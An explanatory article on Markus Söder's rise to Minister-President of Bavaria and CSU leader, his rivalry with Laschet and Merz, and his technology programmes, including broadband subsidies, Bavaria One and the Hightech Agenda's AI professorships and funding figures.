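# Markus Söder: political career and technology policy in Bavaria

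## How did Söder rise from law student to Minister-President?

Markus Söder (born in Nuremberg in 1967) is a German conservative politician. He has been Minister-President of Bavaria, the head of the state's government, since March 2018 and leader of the Christian Social Union (CSU) since January 2019. Under him, Bavaria has spent heavily on technology, especially artificial intelligence. He wants to run again in 2028, according to ntv's *Söder will 2028 erneut antreten* (2026).

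The Bayerische Staatsregierung, Bavaria's state government, states in *Ministerpräsident* that the Minister-President leads the government, represents Bavaria externally and appoints ministers with the consent of the Landtag, the state parliament. The office carries weight because German states control universities and their governments vote on federal laws in the Bundesrat. A Minister-President whose majority in the Landtag passes the budget can create professorships and research institutes without federal approval.

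The federal government is responsible for defence, most tax law and telecommunications. The European Union polices subsidies and wrote the AI Act, its law on artificial intelligence. A state can still spend its own money on a federal task, as Bavaria has done on a large scale with internet lines. Albert Füracker, Söder's successor as finance minister, stressed in a press release (Bayerische Staatsregierung, *FÜRACKER*, 2024) that Bavaria had voluntarily put €2.5 billion into fibre, although the federal government was responsible for it.

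The CSU runs only in Bavaria, and its sister party, the Christian Democratic Union (CDU), runs in the rest of Germany. The two form an alliance, the Union, and nominate a joint candidate for chancellor. This gives a CSU leader a say in national politics that no other state politician gets from a regional party, but he needs the support of the much larger CDU to achieve anything at the federal level.

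### Law, broadcasting and the party

Söder joined the CSU in 1983, at sixteen. From 1987 he studied law at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg on a scholarship from the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, which is close to the CDU. In 1991 he passed the first state examination, which completes a German law degree. Judges and attorneys need a second examination after practical training, but the Bayerische Staatsregierung's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) lists only one for him. He worked as an assistant at the university's chair of ecclesiastical, constitutional and administrative law, then began a traineeship in 1992 at Bayerischer Rundfunk, Bavaria's public broadcaster, where he stayed on as an editor until 1994.

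Söder's career outside politics ended in October 1994, when he entered the Landtag for Nuremberg-West at age 27. He has sat there ever since. He earned his doctorate in 1998 with a dissertation in legal history on how Bavaria's local government law developed between 1802 and 1818.

Söder chaired the CSU's youth organisation from 1995 to 2003 and its media commission from 2000 to 2011. In November 2003 he became the party's general secretary, responsible for running its campaigns and arguing its case in public. He served under Edmund Stoiber, who was then both party leader and Minister-President and had run his own technology programmes. Söder was also part of the Union's team in the 2005 coalition talks that led to Angela Merkel's first government.

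Günther Beckstein succeeded Stoiber as Minister-President in 2007 and brought Söder into government as minister for federal and European affairs. Horst Seehofer replaced Beckstein a year later and made Söder minister for the environment and health. Also in 2008, Söder took over the CSU's district organisation for Nuremberg, Fürth and Schwabach, which he led until 2018. This gave him his own regional base well before he and Seehofer fought over the succession.

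### Banks and lawsuits

Söder became finance minister in November 2011 and held the post for more than six years, longer than he had held any earlier ministry. BayernLB, a state-backed bank, had needed an expensive rescue before he took the job, and EU law allows a government to prop up a bank only if the European Commission approves the aid. Söder oversaw the restructuring intended to win that approval.

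Much of the work involved two of the bank's foreign investments. BayernLB had lost a total of €2 billion over 20 years on MKB, its Hungarian subsidiary, and in 2014 Söder pushed the bank to sell it to the Hungarian government. The other investment was Hypo Alpe-Adria, a regional bank from the Austrian state of Carinthia that BayernLB had once controlled. Its collapse had left Bavaria and Austria suing each other. In 2015 Söder and the Austrian finance minister, Hans Jörg Schelling, agreed on a provisional settlement in which Austria would pay Bavaria €1.23 billion and both sides would drop their cases. Söder had inherited both investments, so the losses are weak evidence about his judgement, but he can claim credit for getting Bavaria out of them.

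He was more willing to go to court on other matters. Bavaria and Germany's other richer states paid into a system of transfers to the poorer ones, and Söder and Seehofer asked the Federal Constitutional Court to back an overhaul of it. The federal government and the states replaced the system, but only from 2020, after Söder had left the ministry. On his initiative, Bavaria also became the first German state to take legal action against Volkswagen over its manipulated emissions tests. The case concerned a loss of at most €700,000 in the pension fund for the state's civil servants. That is a small sum for a state of Bavaria's size, and the signal to voters probably mattered more.

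### Broadband, his first technology programme

After the 2013 state election, Söder's ministry grew and now covered finance, regional development and *Heimat* (home or home region). His official English CV translates *Heimat* as "Regional Identity", while other accounts use "Home Affairs", which wrongly suggests responsibility for the police. Söder also became responsible for bringing fast internet to the countryside, which is the earliest part of his record on technology.

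Söder inherited the broadband subsidy scheme. An official information sheet, the *Bayerisches Breitbandförderprogramm*, dates its first version to December 2012, when the liberal FDP governed with the CSU and the FDP's Martin Zeil ran the economics ministry. Zeil was already praising the progress made in the FDP's *Hochgeschwindigkeitsnetze dringend ausweiten* (2013). Under Söder, the government rewrote the rules in July 2014 to give municipalities better terms and more help in applying.

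*Breitbandausbau in Bayern und verbleibender Investitionsbedarf*, a study by the consultancy WIK-Consult (Wernick, Knips and colleagues, 2020), describes how the revised scheme worked. Municipalities received money for areas that had no modern network and where no private company was likely to build one within three years. The municipality invited bids, and the subsidy closed the gap between an operator's costs for the network and its expected earnings from it. The state paid 60 to 80 per cent of that gap, or 90 per cent in hardship cases, up to a ceiling of between €500,000 and €950,000 per municipality. The higher ceilings were for places with scattered settlement. The new lines had to deliver at least 50 megabits per second (Mbit/s).

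Söder handed out the broadband grants himself, in batches. *SÖDER ÜBERGIBT 55 FÖRDERBESCHEIDE FÜR SCHNELLES INTERNET IN OBERBAYERN* (2017), a press release from the Bayerisches Staatsministerium der Finanzen, describes a ceremony on 13 March 2017 at which 55 municipalities in Upper Bavaria received a total of €19.4 million. The grants ranged from €16,305 for Brunnthal to €916,772 for Kraiburg am Inn. By then, 1,526 municipalities, more than two thirds of those in Bavaria, had received €610.5 million of the up to €1.5 billion the state had set aside. "Broadband is the future," Söder said, arguing that jobs would emerge and survive only where it was available. The ceremonies probably helped his standing with the mayors.

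The money kept flowing after he left the ministry. By early 2020, as Wernick and colleagues report, the grants had reached €1.07 billion, and 2,018 of Bavaria's 2,056 municipalities had entered the scheme. Their figures for households that could get at least 50 Mbit/s allow a comparison with the country as a whole:

| Households with at least 50 Mbit/s | End of 2016 | End of 2017 | End of 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
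| Bavaria | 72.1% | 80.1% | 94.0% |
| Germany | 75.5% | 80.5% | 91.9% |
| Rural Bavaria | 36.7% | 54.0% | 83.9% |
| Rural Germany | 33.8% | 43.8% | 72.8% |

The 2017 column is the closest to Söder's departure in March 2018. In 2017 Bavaria had only caught up with the average overall, but it was ten percentage points ahead in rural areas, where the scheme spent its money. He also deserves part of the credit for the 2019 figures, since lines go into service well after the grants for them are awarded. The employers' association vbw came to a similar view in *Versorgungsgrad der digitalen Infrastruktur in Bayern* (2018), which placed Bavaria first among the German states at 30 Mbit/s and fourth at 50 Mbit/s, up four places in a year.

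The criticism is that much of the money went into fibre that ended at a street cabinet, with old copper wire covering the last stretch to the house. This was quick and cheap, and enough for 50 Mbit/s, but not for gigabit speeds, twenty times as fast, which the federal and Bavarian governments later set as their goal for 2025. Wernick and colleagues expected many of these places to need a second round of subsidy, which they thought would cost more than laying fibre to the house at the start, because construction prices were rising and the company that had built the first network would face few rivals for the second. At the end of 2017 fibre reached the buildings of 10.6 per cent of Bavarian households, above the national 8.0 per cent but low for a programme of this size.

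According to the study, public money also displaced private investment, but the evidence for this is thinner. The claim rests on the fact that nearly every municipality took part, which would also be the case if nearly every municipality had a gap to fill. The Greens in the Landtag, then in opposition, commissioned the study, but it still credits Bavaria with good results over the period. It also notes that an earlier study by the same institute, also for the Greens, had called the state's use of public funds exemplary by German standards.

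Söder's ministry, the Bayerisches Staatsministerium der Finanzen, knew about the speed problem. In the same March 2017 press release, it complained that EU rules forbade subsidies wherever a line already offered 30 Mbit/s, and announced talks with the Commission about a gigabit scheme. It also promised a "farm bonus", which would give higher subsidy rates to municipalities with many outlying hamlets and favour fibre into the building. The bonus came in July 2017, but the gigabit scheme took effect only in March 2020, after a trial in six municipalities.

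Rural Bavaria still lags in fibre coverage. The vbw's *Versorgungsgrad der digitalen Infrastruktur in Bayern* (2025) reports that fibre reached 35.1 per cent of firms in Bavaria's rural commercial areas, against 44.3 per cent nationally, while Bavaria was ahead in the cities. It is hard to tell how much of the rural gap goes back to the choices of 2014, since Söder's own government had seven years in between to correct them. The Bayerische Staatsregierung says the state has invested more than €2.6 billion in broadband since 2014.

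### Hotspots and hackers

Söder also announced the first of two smaller projects from the same years that had a numerical target and a deadline. He introduced this project, free public Wi-Fi, in a government policy statement (a formal speech to parliament) on 27 November 2014, according to Akosim's *"WLAN gratis"/Public WLAN für Bayern?* (2015). A year later he presented the full plan, which called for at least 10,000 hotspots by 2020 at a cost of about €10 million, according to the Bayerische Staatsregierung's *SÖDER* (2015). The state would pay for installation and the municipalities for operation, and users would need no password or registration. The government later doubled the target to 20,000 and reached it ahead of schedule in June 2019, according to the Bayerische Staatsregierung's *FÜRACKER* (2019).

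The second was a state office for IT security, the first in any German state. It protects the government's computers and networks against attack and advises municipalities. Söder, who was also the state's chief information officer, opened it in Nuremberg in January 2018, weeks before he became Minister-President. In the Bayerische Staatsregierung's *SÖDER* (2018), he said it would start with about 30 staff and have 200 experts by the end of 2020. In December 2022 it had only about 120, according to the Bayerische Staatsregierung's *FÜRACKER* (2022), a release for the office's fifth anniversary that does not mention the earlier target. By then the office was blocking some 5,500 malicious emails a day. Hiring security specialists on public salaries is harder than installing routers in town halls, and Söder's later promises of professorships would also depend on hiring.

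### The succession to Seehofer

Seehofer had brought Söder into two of his cabinets, but the two men had been at odds for years over who would lead Bavaria next. In the federal election of September 2017, the CSU fell to 38.8 per cent in Bavaria, from 49.3 per cent four years earlier, and the party wanted someone held responsible. To remain party leader, Seehofer agreed to hand the state government to Söder. He then went to Berlin as interior minister in Merkel's new cabinet.

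On 16 March 2018 the Landtag elected Söder Minister-President with 99 of the 169 votes cast and 64 against, a better result than Seehofer's in 2013. Seehofer, his rival, remained CSU leader for another ten months. Söder then took over the party as well, after it had lost its absolute majority in a state election.

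## Why did he become party leader but not candidate for chancellor?

In the state election of 14 October 2018, seven months after Söder took office, the CSU lost more than ten percentage points and fell to about 37 per cent, its worst result since 1950. The party had spent the summer quarrelling with Merkel over asylum, and it lost voters to both the Greens and the Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party standing in a Bavarian state election for the first time.

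| Share of the vote | 2013 | 2018 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSU | 47.7% | 37.2% | 37.0% |
| Free Voters | 9.0% | 11.6% | 15.8% |
| Greens | 8.6% | 17.6% | 14.4% |
| AfD | did not stand | 10.2% | 14.6% |

The CSU now held 85 of 205 seats and needed a partner. Söder could have governed with the Greens, but he chose the Free Voters, a smaller party rooted in local politics and rural districts, whose views were closer to the CSU's. Their similar views made it easy to reach a coalition agreement, but the two parties compete for the same rural voters. The Free Voters' leader, Hubert Aiwanger, became economics minister and Söder's deputy.

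Söder had been the CSU's lead candidate, so he was partly responsible for the defeat. Seehofer took more of the blame and gave up the party leadership, because he had led the fight with Merkel as federal interior minister. Söder's one obvious rival for the post, Manfred Weber, was about to lead Europe's conservatives into the 2019 European election and declined to run. On 19 January 2019 a party conference elected Söder, the only candidate, with 87.4 per cent of the vote.

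Söder then changed his tone. In 2018 he had talked harshly about asylum and ordered crosses hung at the entrances of state buildings. In 2019 he adopted a popular petition to protect bees, spoke up for climate protection and announced the Hightech Agenda, his research spending programme. The change won him new admirers outside Bavaria, but it also let his critics in the CDU argue two years later that nobody could be sure what he believed.

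### The pandemic makes him a national figure

In March 2020 Söder became the first Minister-President to announce a lockdown for a whole state. He happened to chair the conference of Minister-Presidents that year, so he regularly sat beside Merkel on television when she explained new restrictions. Voters across the country saw a state politician who seemed decisive and stood close to a popular chancellor.

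His approval in Bavaria rose above 90 per cent, and in a May 2020 poll, 53 per cent of Germans favoured him as the Union's candidate for chancellor. Merkel had already said she would not run again. When asked about his ambitions, Söder repeatedly said that his place was in Bavaria.

Söder's poll ratings that spring partly reflected voters' tendency to rally behind whoever governs in an emergency, and Merkel's ratings rose too. His handling of the crisis also had failures. In August 2020, about 44,000 travellers who had taken free coronavirus tests on returning to Bavaria were still waiting for their results, including more than 900 who were infected. But he remained far more popular than any potential rival in the CDU.

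### Nine days in April 2021

The CDU and CSU have no rule for choosing their joint candidate. Usually the two party leaders agree on one and their boards confirm the choice, with the CDU having first claim as the larger party. The CSU had supplied the candidate twice. In 1979 the two parties' members of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, voted for Franz Josef Strauß over a CDU rival, and in January 2002 Merkel, then the new leader of the CDU, conceded to Stoiber over breakfast at his house. Söder could therefore cite precedents for a CSU candidate and for a vote of the parliamentary group, but his opponents could object that both men had lost the election that followed.

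In January 2021 the CDU elected Armin Laschet, Minister-President of North Rhine-Westphalia, the most populous state, as its new leader. He narrowly beat Friedrich Merz, a former leader of the parliamentary group who was further to the right. Two months later the CDU lost state elections in Baden-Württemberg and Rhineland-Palatinate, just as the public learned that several Union politicians had earned commissions on deals for protective masks. The Union's lead in the national polls shrank, and CDU members of the Bundestag began to fear for their seats.

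On 11 April both men told the leadership of the parliamentary group that they were willing to run. Söder said he would stand only if the CDU wanted him, and that he would accept a refusal without a grudge.

The next day, the CDU's leading bodies backed Laschet and the CSU's leadership backed Söder. Söder did not withdraw, and argued that a handful of committee members could not settle the matter against the wishes of the party's base and the voters. Laschet's supporters saw this as a broken promise, while Söder's thought the CDU consisted of more than its committees.

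Both candidates appeared before the full parliamentary group on 13 April, at a meeting of about four hours. Most of those who spoke favoured Söder, including many from the CDU. Over the following days he also gained the support of the Union's youth organisation and Reiner Haseloff, the CDU Minister-President of Saxony-Anhalt. Haseloff faced a state election in June and argued that the choice had to depend on who was more likely to win. Laschet kept the support of most of the CDU's state leaders, including Volker Bouffier of Hesse. Wolfgang Schäuble, the president of the Bundestag and the party's most senior figure, also backed him, as did Merz, whom Laschet had just defeated.

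Söder based his case on the polls, in which he led Laschet by well over two to one, and by more among the Union's own supporters. Laschet pointed out that the CDU had chosen him as its leader three months earlier, that its elected bodies had confirmed him, and that he governed a state of 18 million people with a working coalition.

Söder and Laschet had until 19 April to agree on which of them would run for chancellor. Overnight talks in Berlin failed, and around midday on the 19th Söder announced that the CDU should decide and that he would respect the result. Laschet called a special meeting of the CDU's federal board for that evening. After more than six hours of argument by video link, the board voted 31 to 9 for Laschet, with six abstentions. On 20 April Söder said the die was cast and promised Laschet his support.

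### Why the CDU refused him

In the CSU's account, a few dozen officials overruled the members, the parliamentary group and the public. The September 2021 election result seemed to support this view. The Union won 24.1 per cent, the worst result in its history, and lost the chancellorship to the Social Democrats (SPD). Laschet had made serious mistakes in the campaign, above all when he was filmed laughing during a visit to a flood-hit town. Weeks before the vote, the CSU's general secretary, Markus Blume, had said publicly that the Union would be doing better with Söder as its candidate.

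Laschet's camp countered that a party that dropped its leader after three months because of bad polls would have no authority left and would encourage the CSU to put it under the same pressure again. Some in the CDU also distrusted Söder personally, citing his changes of position and his fight with Seehofer. They later blamed him for part of the election defeat because he and his circle had kept criticising Laschet's campaign after promising to support it.

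Nobody can know whether Söder would have won. Polls five months before an election are a poor guide, and his lead over Laschet had grown during a pandemic that voters were tiring of. Haseloff, who had feared for his state election, won it easily in June with Laschet as the Union's candidate. In Bavaria, the CSU took only 31.7 per cent in September, a very weak result for a party whose leader was supposed to be the stronger candidate, although Laschet's unpopularity also hurt the party. There is still a good case that Söder would have done better than the Union's 24.1 per cent, because the SPD finished less than two points ahead and Laschet's personal ratings were very low.

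Despite his wider popularity, Söder was unpopular with the people who could vote on 19 April. He might have done better in the parliamentary group, where some members were pressing for a ballot, but he left the decision to the CDU, which in effect meant its board, and the board had already backed his opponent. He had also denied any interest in the candidacy for so long that he had little time to find allies among the CDU's state leaders. Pressing for a ballot in the group would have risked an open split between the two parties, which is perhaps why he stopped.

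### Re-election in Bavaria and support for Merz

The CSU re-elected Söder as leader in September 2021 with 87.6 per cent of the vote, and he turned his attention back to Bavaria. The party won 37.0 per cent in the state election of October 2023, slightly less than in 2018. Söder had ruled out the Greens as a coalition partner before the election, which left him dependent on Aiwanger.

This proved awkward six weeks before the vote, when the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported on an antisemitic leaflet from Aiwanger's schooldays. Aiwanger denied writing it, and his brother said he had written it himself. Söder made Aiwanger, his deputy, answer 25 written questions and then kept him in office, arguing that dismissing him would be disproportionate. Many rural voters sided with Aiwanger, and the Free Voters gained more than four percentage points. The coalition continued with 122 of 203 seats, and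 on 31 October the Landtag re-elected Söder by 120 votes to 76.

In 2024 the Union had to choose a candidate again, but this time there was no contest. Merz had led the CDU since 2022. Söder said he was ready to run, but Hendrik Wüst, Laschet's successor in North Rhine-Westphalia, endorsed Merz in September, and Söder did the same a day later. Söder could not win a majority in the CDU without Wüst's large state party. The Union won the election of February 2025, and Merz became chancellor in May in a coalition with the SPD. The CSU received the interior, research and agriculture ministries, while Söder stayed in Munich.

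Support for him in his party has weakened a little. In December 2025 delegates elected him leader for the fifth time with 83.6 per cent, his lowest result so far (Knauth, *Markus Söder: CSU eröffnet Parteitag*, 2026). His plan to run again in 2028 has drawn criticism and a petition about term limits (RTL, 2026), though he sees no alternative to himself.

Under Bavarian law, a petition signed by a tenth of the electorate goes to the Landtag, and if the Landtag rejects it, the voters decide. Söder is in a weak position to object on principle, because in 2018 his government proposed limiting a Minister-President to ten years. The plan failed only because it lacked the two-thirds majority in the Landtag that a constitutional change requires. He will complete ten years in office in March 2028. Whether a new limit would stop him depends on whether it counts the years he has already served.

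### The chancellor question returns in 2026

In late July 2026, the business newspaper *Handelsblatt* asked Söder whether he would be available as a candidate for chancellor if needed. He said that the chapter was closed and that the question would not arise in future either. It came up again within six weeks, after the CDU suffered a historically bad result in the September state election in Saxony-Anhalt. Many in the party held Merz partly responsible, and journalists began to name possible successors. They named Söder and Wüst most often, according to Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Hat Markus Söder wirklich eine Chance auf das Kanzleramt?* (2026).

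Söder expressed loyalty to Merz that month but left some room for doubt. He told *Bild am Sonntag* that the CSU would "under no circumstances" bring down the chancellor. Asked whether he could rule it out for the CDU as well, he replied that he was not its leader, which some heard as a dig at Merz. He said on Bavarian television that he was convinced Merz was still the right man. He said only of himself that he was Minister-President and did everything to keep Bavaria strong. He also warned that the early collapse of another federal government would give the AfD a penalty kick with no goalkeeper.

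According to the Pforzheimer-Zeitung, many in the Union thought Söder better able than Merz or Wüst to take on the AfD, especially on social media, and Saxony's CDU Minister-President, Michael Kretschmer, praised his ability to fill a festival tent. But Söder no longer had the large lead in popularity that had been the core of his argument against Laschet in 2021, and Wüst now ranked slightly above him. His party was still an obstacle, because a chancellor from the CSU would have no direct authority over the CDU and would constantly need its leader's support. Some in the CDU also expected that he would never hand the office back.

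The chancellorship was not vacant either. The Bundestag would have to elect any successor, so in practice the SPD would have to agree. Whoever took over would also inherit the same problems. *Markus Söder als Kanzlerkandidat?* (Müller, 2026) reported experts' views of Söder's chances under a headline quoting the verdict that the need would have to be "really great". *CDU-Ministerpräsidenten stärken Merz den Rücken* (Fischer, 2026) reported that the CDU's state leaders declared their solidarity with Merz in mid-September, but speculation that they might topple him continued. The Bayerische Staatszeitung reported this speculation shortly before the elections in Berlin and Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania, along with Söder's prediction that the CDU's leadership would stand by the chancellor.

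Merz stayed in office after those elections, and in October Söder gave a firmer answer. Asked on the talk show *Caren Miosga* whether he could imagine succeeding Merz, he said, "Friedrich Merz remains chancellor." Lada-Klein's *Markus Söder* (2026) interprets this as a clear refusal, but the answer does not rule out a bid if Merz loses office. On the same programme, Söder promoted Ilse Aigner, the CSU president of the Landtag, for Federal President, an office that falls vacant in 2027.

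Söder proposed her again at the CSU's congress in Munich on 23 October. The delegates cheered, but the CDU had tried to restrain the CSU shortly before, and people in the CDU said it still meant to nominate its own candidate. When Merz spoke the next day, he praised Söder and appealed for unity between the two parties but did not mention the proposal, according to Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Merz beschwört Zusammenhalt mit CSU* (2026). He also conceded that the Union had no exclusive claim to the chancellery. Söder attacked the Left party and demanded that the federal government pass its reforms before Christmas, according to MOZ's *CSU-Parteitag*.

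Söder's position in Bavaria explains why his name keeps coming up. While the CDU was falling in the polls, the CSU stood close to its last election result in Bavaria, according to ntv's *Söder nutzt Merz' Abwärtstrend für neuen Aufstieg* (2026). That result, 37 per cent, was low by the CSU's standards. Nationally, a poll for the broadcaster ZDF showed that the AfD had widened its lead over the Union again by mid-November, according to Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Umfrage* (2026). Later that month, Söder argued that the AfD had reached its peak in both Germany and Bavaria, according to dpa's *In Deutschland wie in Bayern* (2026).

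## How did technology and AI become a signature of his government?

Bavarian heads of government built reputations on technology long before Söder. In *Hightechland Bayern*, the state's science minister, Blume (2023), reminded the Landtag that Franz Josef Strauß had promoted aerospace. Stoiber had followed with a "future offensive", a "high-tech offensive" and a policy of building clusters of firms and research institutes. He raised much of the money by selling the state's shares in companies. Söder ended his big technology speech in 2019 by quoting Strauß and Stoiber.

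### The digital package of June 2018

Söder's cabinet adopted his first large programme, a digital package, at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) on 26 June 2018, three months after he took office. Tubbesing (2018), in *Bavaria, Germany, wants to become a top AI location*, valued the package at six billion euros but added that the state had already planned much of it.

Most of the money was approved before Söder took over from Seehofer. Seehofer's cabinet, with Söder as finance minister, had approved about €3 billion and 2,000 posts for 2018 to 2022 (Bayerische Staatsregierung, *Bericht aus der Kabinettssitzung vom 30. Mai 2017*, 2017), and an earlier programme had provided about €2.5 billion. *Zukunft in BAYERN DIGITAL gestalten* (Bayerisches Staatsministerium für Digitales, 2019) gives a total of €6 billion for 2015 to 2022, which leaves roughly €0.5 billion for anything Söder added.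 On 26 June 2018, his government gave the total as more than €5.5 billion (Bayerische Staatsregierung, *Bericht aus der Kabinettssitzung vom 26. Juni 2018*, 2018). A month later, it was inviting guests to a congress on a programme of "around 6 billion" (Bayerische Staatsregierung, *Terminhinweis*, 2018).

A network for AI research was the part that was recognisably Söder's. It was to have about €280 million and 95 posts over five years, with sites in seven cities. The plan included six new professorships each at TUM, Munich's Ludwig Maximilian University (LMU) and the University of Würzburg. The Bavarian government later earmarked about €130 million of the money for universities. The other €150 million would go to research institutes outside them, and the budget for 2019 and 2020 contained €52.5 million of that share (Bayerische Staatsregierung, 2019). This was about a third of the share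 in two of the five years, only slightly behind an even pace. The budget also created six professorships across the three universities, a modest start for a state that wanted to be among the world's leading AI regions.

After the October election, Söder also created a ministry for digital affairs, by its own account the first of its kind in Germany. It handled strategy and coordination, while most of the research money stayed with the science and economics ministries.

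### Bavaria One

On 2 October 2018, twelve days before that election, the cabinet adopted a space programme called Bavaria One. It promised more than €700 million, a Bavarian earth observation satellite and a 400-metre test track for the Hyperloop, a proposed system of capsules travelling through a nearly airless tube, according to the Bayerische Staatsregierung's *Bericht aus der Kabinettssitzung vom 2. Oktober 2018* (2018). Söder tweeted a Bavaria One logo without explanation, and many users ridiculed it. Some called the programme "Little Söder's Journey to the Moon", after a German children's tale, as DW's *Bavaria One* reported. He replied that the logo came from the Union's youth organisation, which had used it as a campaign gag. Söder stood by the plan the following January, although it had looked like an election stunt, according to the Duitsland Instituut's *Beierse minister-president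 Söder zet ruimtevaartplannen door* (2019).

Most of the substance was a new aerospace faculty at TUM. The university already had 20 chairs in the field, and the state promised 30 more, with 132 posts in all and over €30 million a year. The number of students more than doubled in three years, to 1,590 in 2023, according to Blume. The number of professors grew more slowly. The Bayerische Staatsregierung's *Hightech Agenda Bayern*, which has figures up to April 2025, lists 28 professorships at the faculty. If the two counts use the same definition, that is a net gain of eight in nearly seven years. The target is about 50 by the end of 2030.

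It took nearly eight years to get the satellites into orbit. In July 2026 a rocket from California carried up five, built in Bavaria and weighing 14 kilograms each, according to the Bayerische Staatsregierung's *Bericht aus der Kabinettssitzung vom 7. Juli 2026* (2026). They cost the state €18.2 million and should supply regular images of parts of Bavaria from 2027, for example to spot forest damage early. The government will decide on a full mission after this trial.

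It is hard to find out how much of the €700 million Bavaria has spent. In July 2021 Albert Duin, an FDP member of the Landtag, asked for the amount and a list of the companies receiving money. The Bayerischer Landtag's *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 06.07.2021* (2021) withholds the entire answer from print on data protection grounds. Data protection is an understandable reason to withhold the list of companies, but not a total. Five years later the government disclosed that the economics ministry alone had approved over €255 million for space since 2018. That figure counts approved grants, which are not yet payments, and excludes the science ministry's spending on the TUM faculty, so subtracting it from €700 million would not show how much remains unspent.

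### Two billion euros in four parts

Both programmes fed into the Hightech Agenda, which Söder presented in a government policy statement on 10 October 2019. Söder (2019), in *Hightech Agenda Bavaria*, promised the Landtag €2 billion by the end of the legislative period in 2023, along with 1,000 new professorships and 10,000 new university places. He divided the money as follows:

| Part | Total | Main uses |
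|---|---|---|
| AI and "SuperTech" | €600 million | AI 360, aerospace 90, clean technology 80, quantum technology 70 |
| Renovation and acceleration | €600 million | University and research buildings 400, regional projects 150, mobile phone coverage 50 |
| Higher education reform | €400 million | Better pay for top professors, less teaching, more freedom for universities |
| Small and medium-sized firms | €400 million | Digital fund 230, car industry fund 120, start-up fund 50 |

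The speech opened with AI, which also dominated the publicity, but AI received 18 per cent of the money, less than university and research buildings did. Söder wanted existing professors to teach less and do more research, so some of the 1,000 new professors would make up for the lost teaching hours rather than add capacity.

Söder acknowledged that many of the projects in the programme had been announced long before without full financing. The cabinet had presented the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems near Munich, for example, as a flagship in June 2018, but sixteen months later Söder told the Landtag that its financing was still incomplete. Adding up the programmes of 2018 and 2019 therefore counts some projects twice. The government's current account of the Hightech Agenda also lists the €700 million for aerospace.

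### Robots in Munich, cars in Ingolstadt

Söder planned to use the €360 million to create 100 AI chairs, which are professorships with their own staff and equipment. He pointed out that the federal government was planning the same number for the whole country, while neighbouring Baden-Württemberg planned 20.

Munich was the centre, with intelligent robotics as its focus and 22 chairs at LMU and TUM for subjects ranging from machine learning to the ethics of AI. Three other cities each received a specialty:

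- Würzburg took data science, with an institute that the university had wanted for years.
- Ingolstadt, where Audi builds cars, took mobility: AI in car production, self-driving vehicles and pilotless aircraft.
- Erlangen, a centre of the medical technology industry, took health, including surgical and nursing robots and new ways of processing images from inside the body.

Nuremberg, Söder's home city, would get a new technical university in the medium term, with a looser brief to apply AI in new fields.

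Another 50 chairs were open to competition among universities and colleges not yet included in the plan, which leaves 28 for the cities outside Munich. Twelve universities of applied sciences succeeded in the competition in May 2020, according to idw's *Zwölf bayerische HAWs erfolgreich im KI-Wettbewerb im Rahmen der Hightech Agenda Bayern* (2020). These institutions train engineers and work closely with local firms, but their professors traditionally teach far more than university professors and have fewer research staff.

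The division makes industrial sense, since a carmaker's suppliers near Ingolstadt can use research on driving more easily than research on prostheses. It also made political sense for a party that competes with the Free Voters for rural votes. But AI researchers tend to do their best work near many others and with access to large computers, and a handful of professors in a small town has neither. Söder defended the division by arguing that a computer network is stronger than a single central computer. That may hold for applied projects with local firms, but I would not expect it to hold for basic research, where Munich competes with Zurich and London.

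### "No new debt"

Söder told the Landtag that Bavaria would balance its budget, raise no taxes and take on no new debt. He found the money by repaying old debt more slowly. The state had planned to repay €750 million in 2020 and €1 billion in each of the next two years, and he cut the three repayments to €50 million each. This freed €2.6 billion over the three years, €600 million more than the announced cost of the programme.

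The claim was literally true, but by the end of 2022 Bavaria would owe €2.6 billion more than under the old plan, the same as if it had kept up its repayments and borrowed that amount.

Postponing debt repayment to fund investment was a defensible choice in October 2019. Investors were accepting negative interest rates, the universities had a backlog of building work, and Söder could cite economists at the Ifo Institute and the Institut der deutschen Wirtschaft who favoured investment over early repayment. But the postponement freed money only once, while professors' salaries would have to be paid for decades. Within months, the pandemic led Bavaria to borrow on a far larger scale.

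### From two billion to seven

In September 2020 the cabinet added the Hightech Agenda Plus, which brought forward measures planned for later years and started new projects. By 2023 Blume put the total at €3.5 billion. Söder promised a further €2 billion in *Raumfahrtland Bayern* to continue the programme until 2027, bringing the total to €5.5 billion. In October 2025 he spoke of €6 billion in a message to a Bavarian rocket builder, quoted by Isar Aerospace (2025).

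In June 2026 Claudia Köhler, a Green member of the Landtag, asked which of four figures for the programme's funding was correct. According to her question in the Bayerischer Landtag's *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 09.06.2026* (2026), Söder had said seven billion euros when he inaugurated a supercomputer and "around six billion" in the Landtag on 21 May. The figure on the programme's website was 5.5 billion, and the state budgets for 2020 to 2027 added up to 5.17 billion.

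The science ministry replied that the figures covered different periods. The €5.5 billion figure covered the period to 2027, when the current agreement with the universities expires, and projections to the end of the legislative period or the decade were higher. None of the figures included an extra €1 billion for research infrastructure in the current two-year budget.

This explains a good deal, because permanent posts add to the total every year even if the government funds nothing new. A rise from 5.5 to seven billion can simply mean that Söder is counting more years of the same salaries. The reply does not explain the gap between 5.5 and 5.17 billion, however, or give a figure for money actually spent. Köhler's total comes closest, but it shows what the government was permitted to spend, and universities do not pay salaries for professorships they have not yet filled.

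The supercomputer was Blue Lion, at the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre in Garching, near Munich. The centre is also receiving a quantum computer, Euro-Q-Exa, and belongs to HammerHAI, one of the European Union's "AI factories", which give researchers and firms access to computing power. Since 2024, it has been working with the university computing centre in Erlangen to build BayernKI, a set of machines for AI research in Bavaria. Blue Lion is part of a national plan and Euro-Q-Exa part of a European one, so Bavaria cannot claim sole credit for all of this. Bavaria's digital ministry had scheduled the centre's next big machine for 2023, and Blue Lion arrived at least two years later.

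### Hiring, building and results

Hiring is the best evidence that the government delivered. In April 2023, a few months before the original deadline, universities had filled 62.4 per cent of the 1,000 professorships and 71 per cent of the 100 AI posts. Two years later they had filled 92 per cent of the professorships and were negotiating to fill another 6 per cent, and the Bavarian government counts 99 occupied AI chairs. These are the government's own numbers, but they are easy to check against the names on university websites. The hiring ran late but nearly reached its target, a better result than the state office for IT security achieved.

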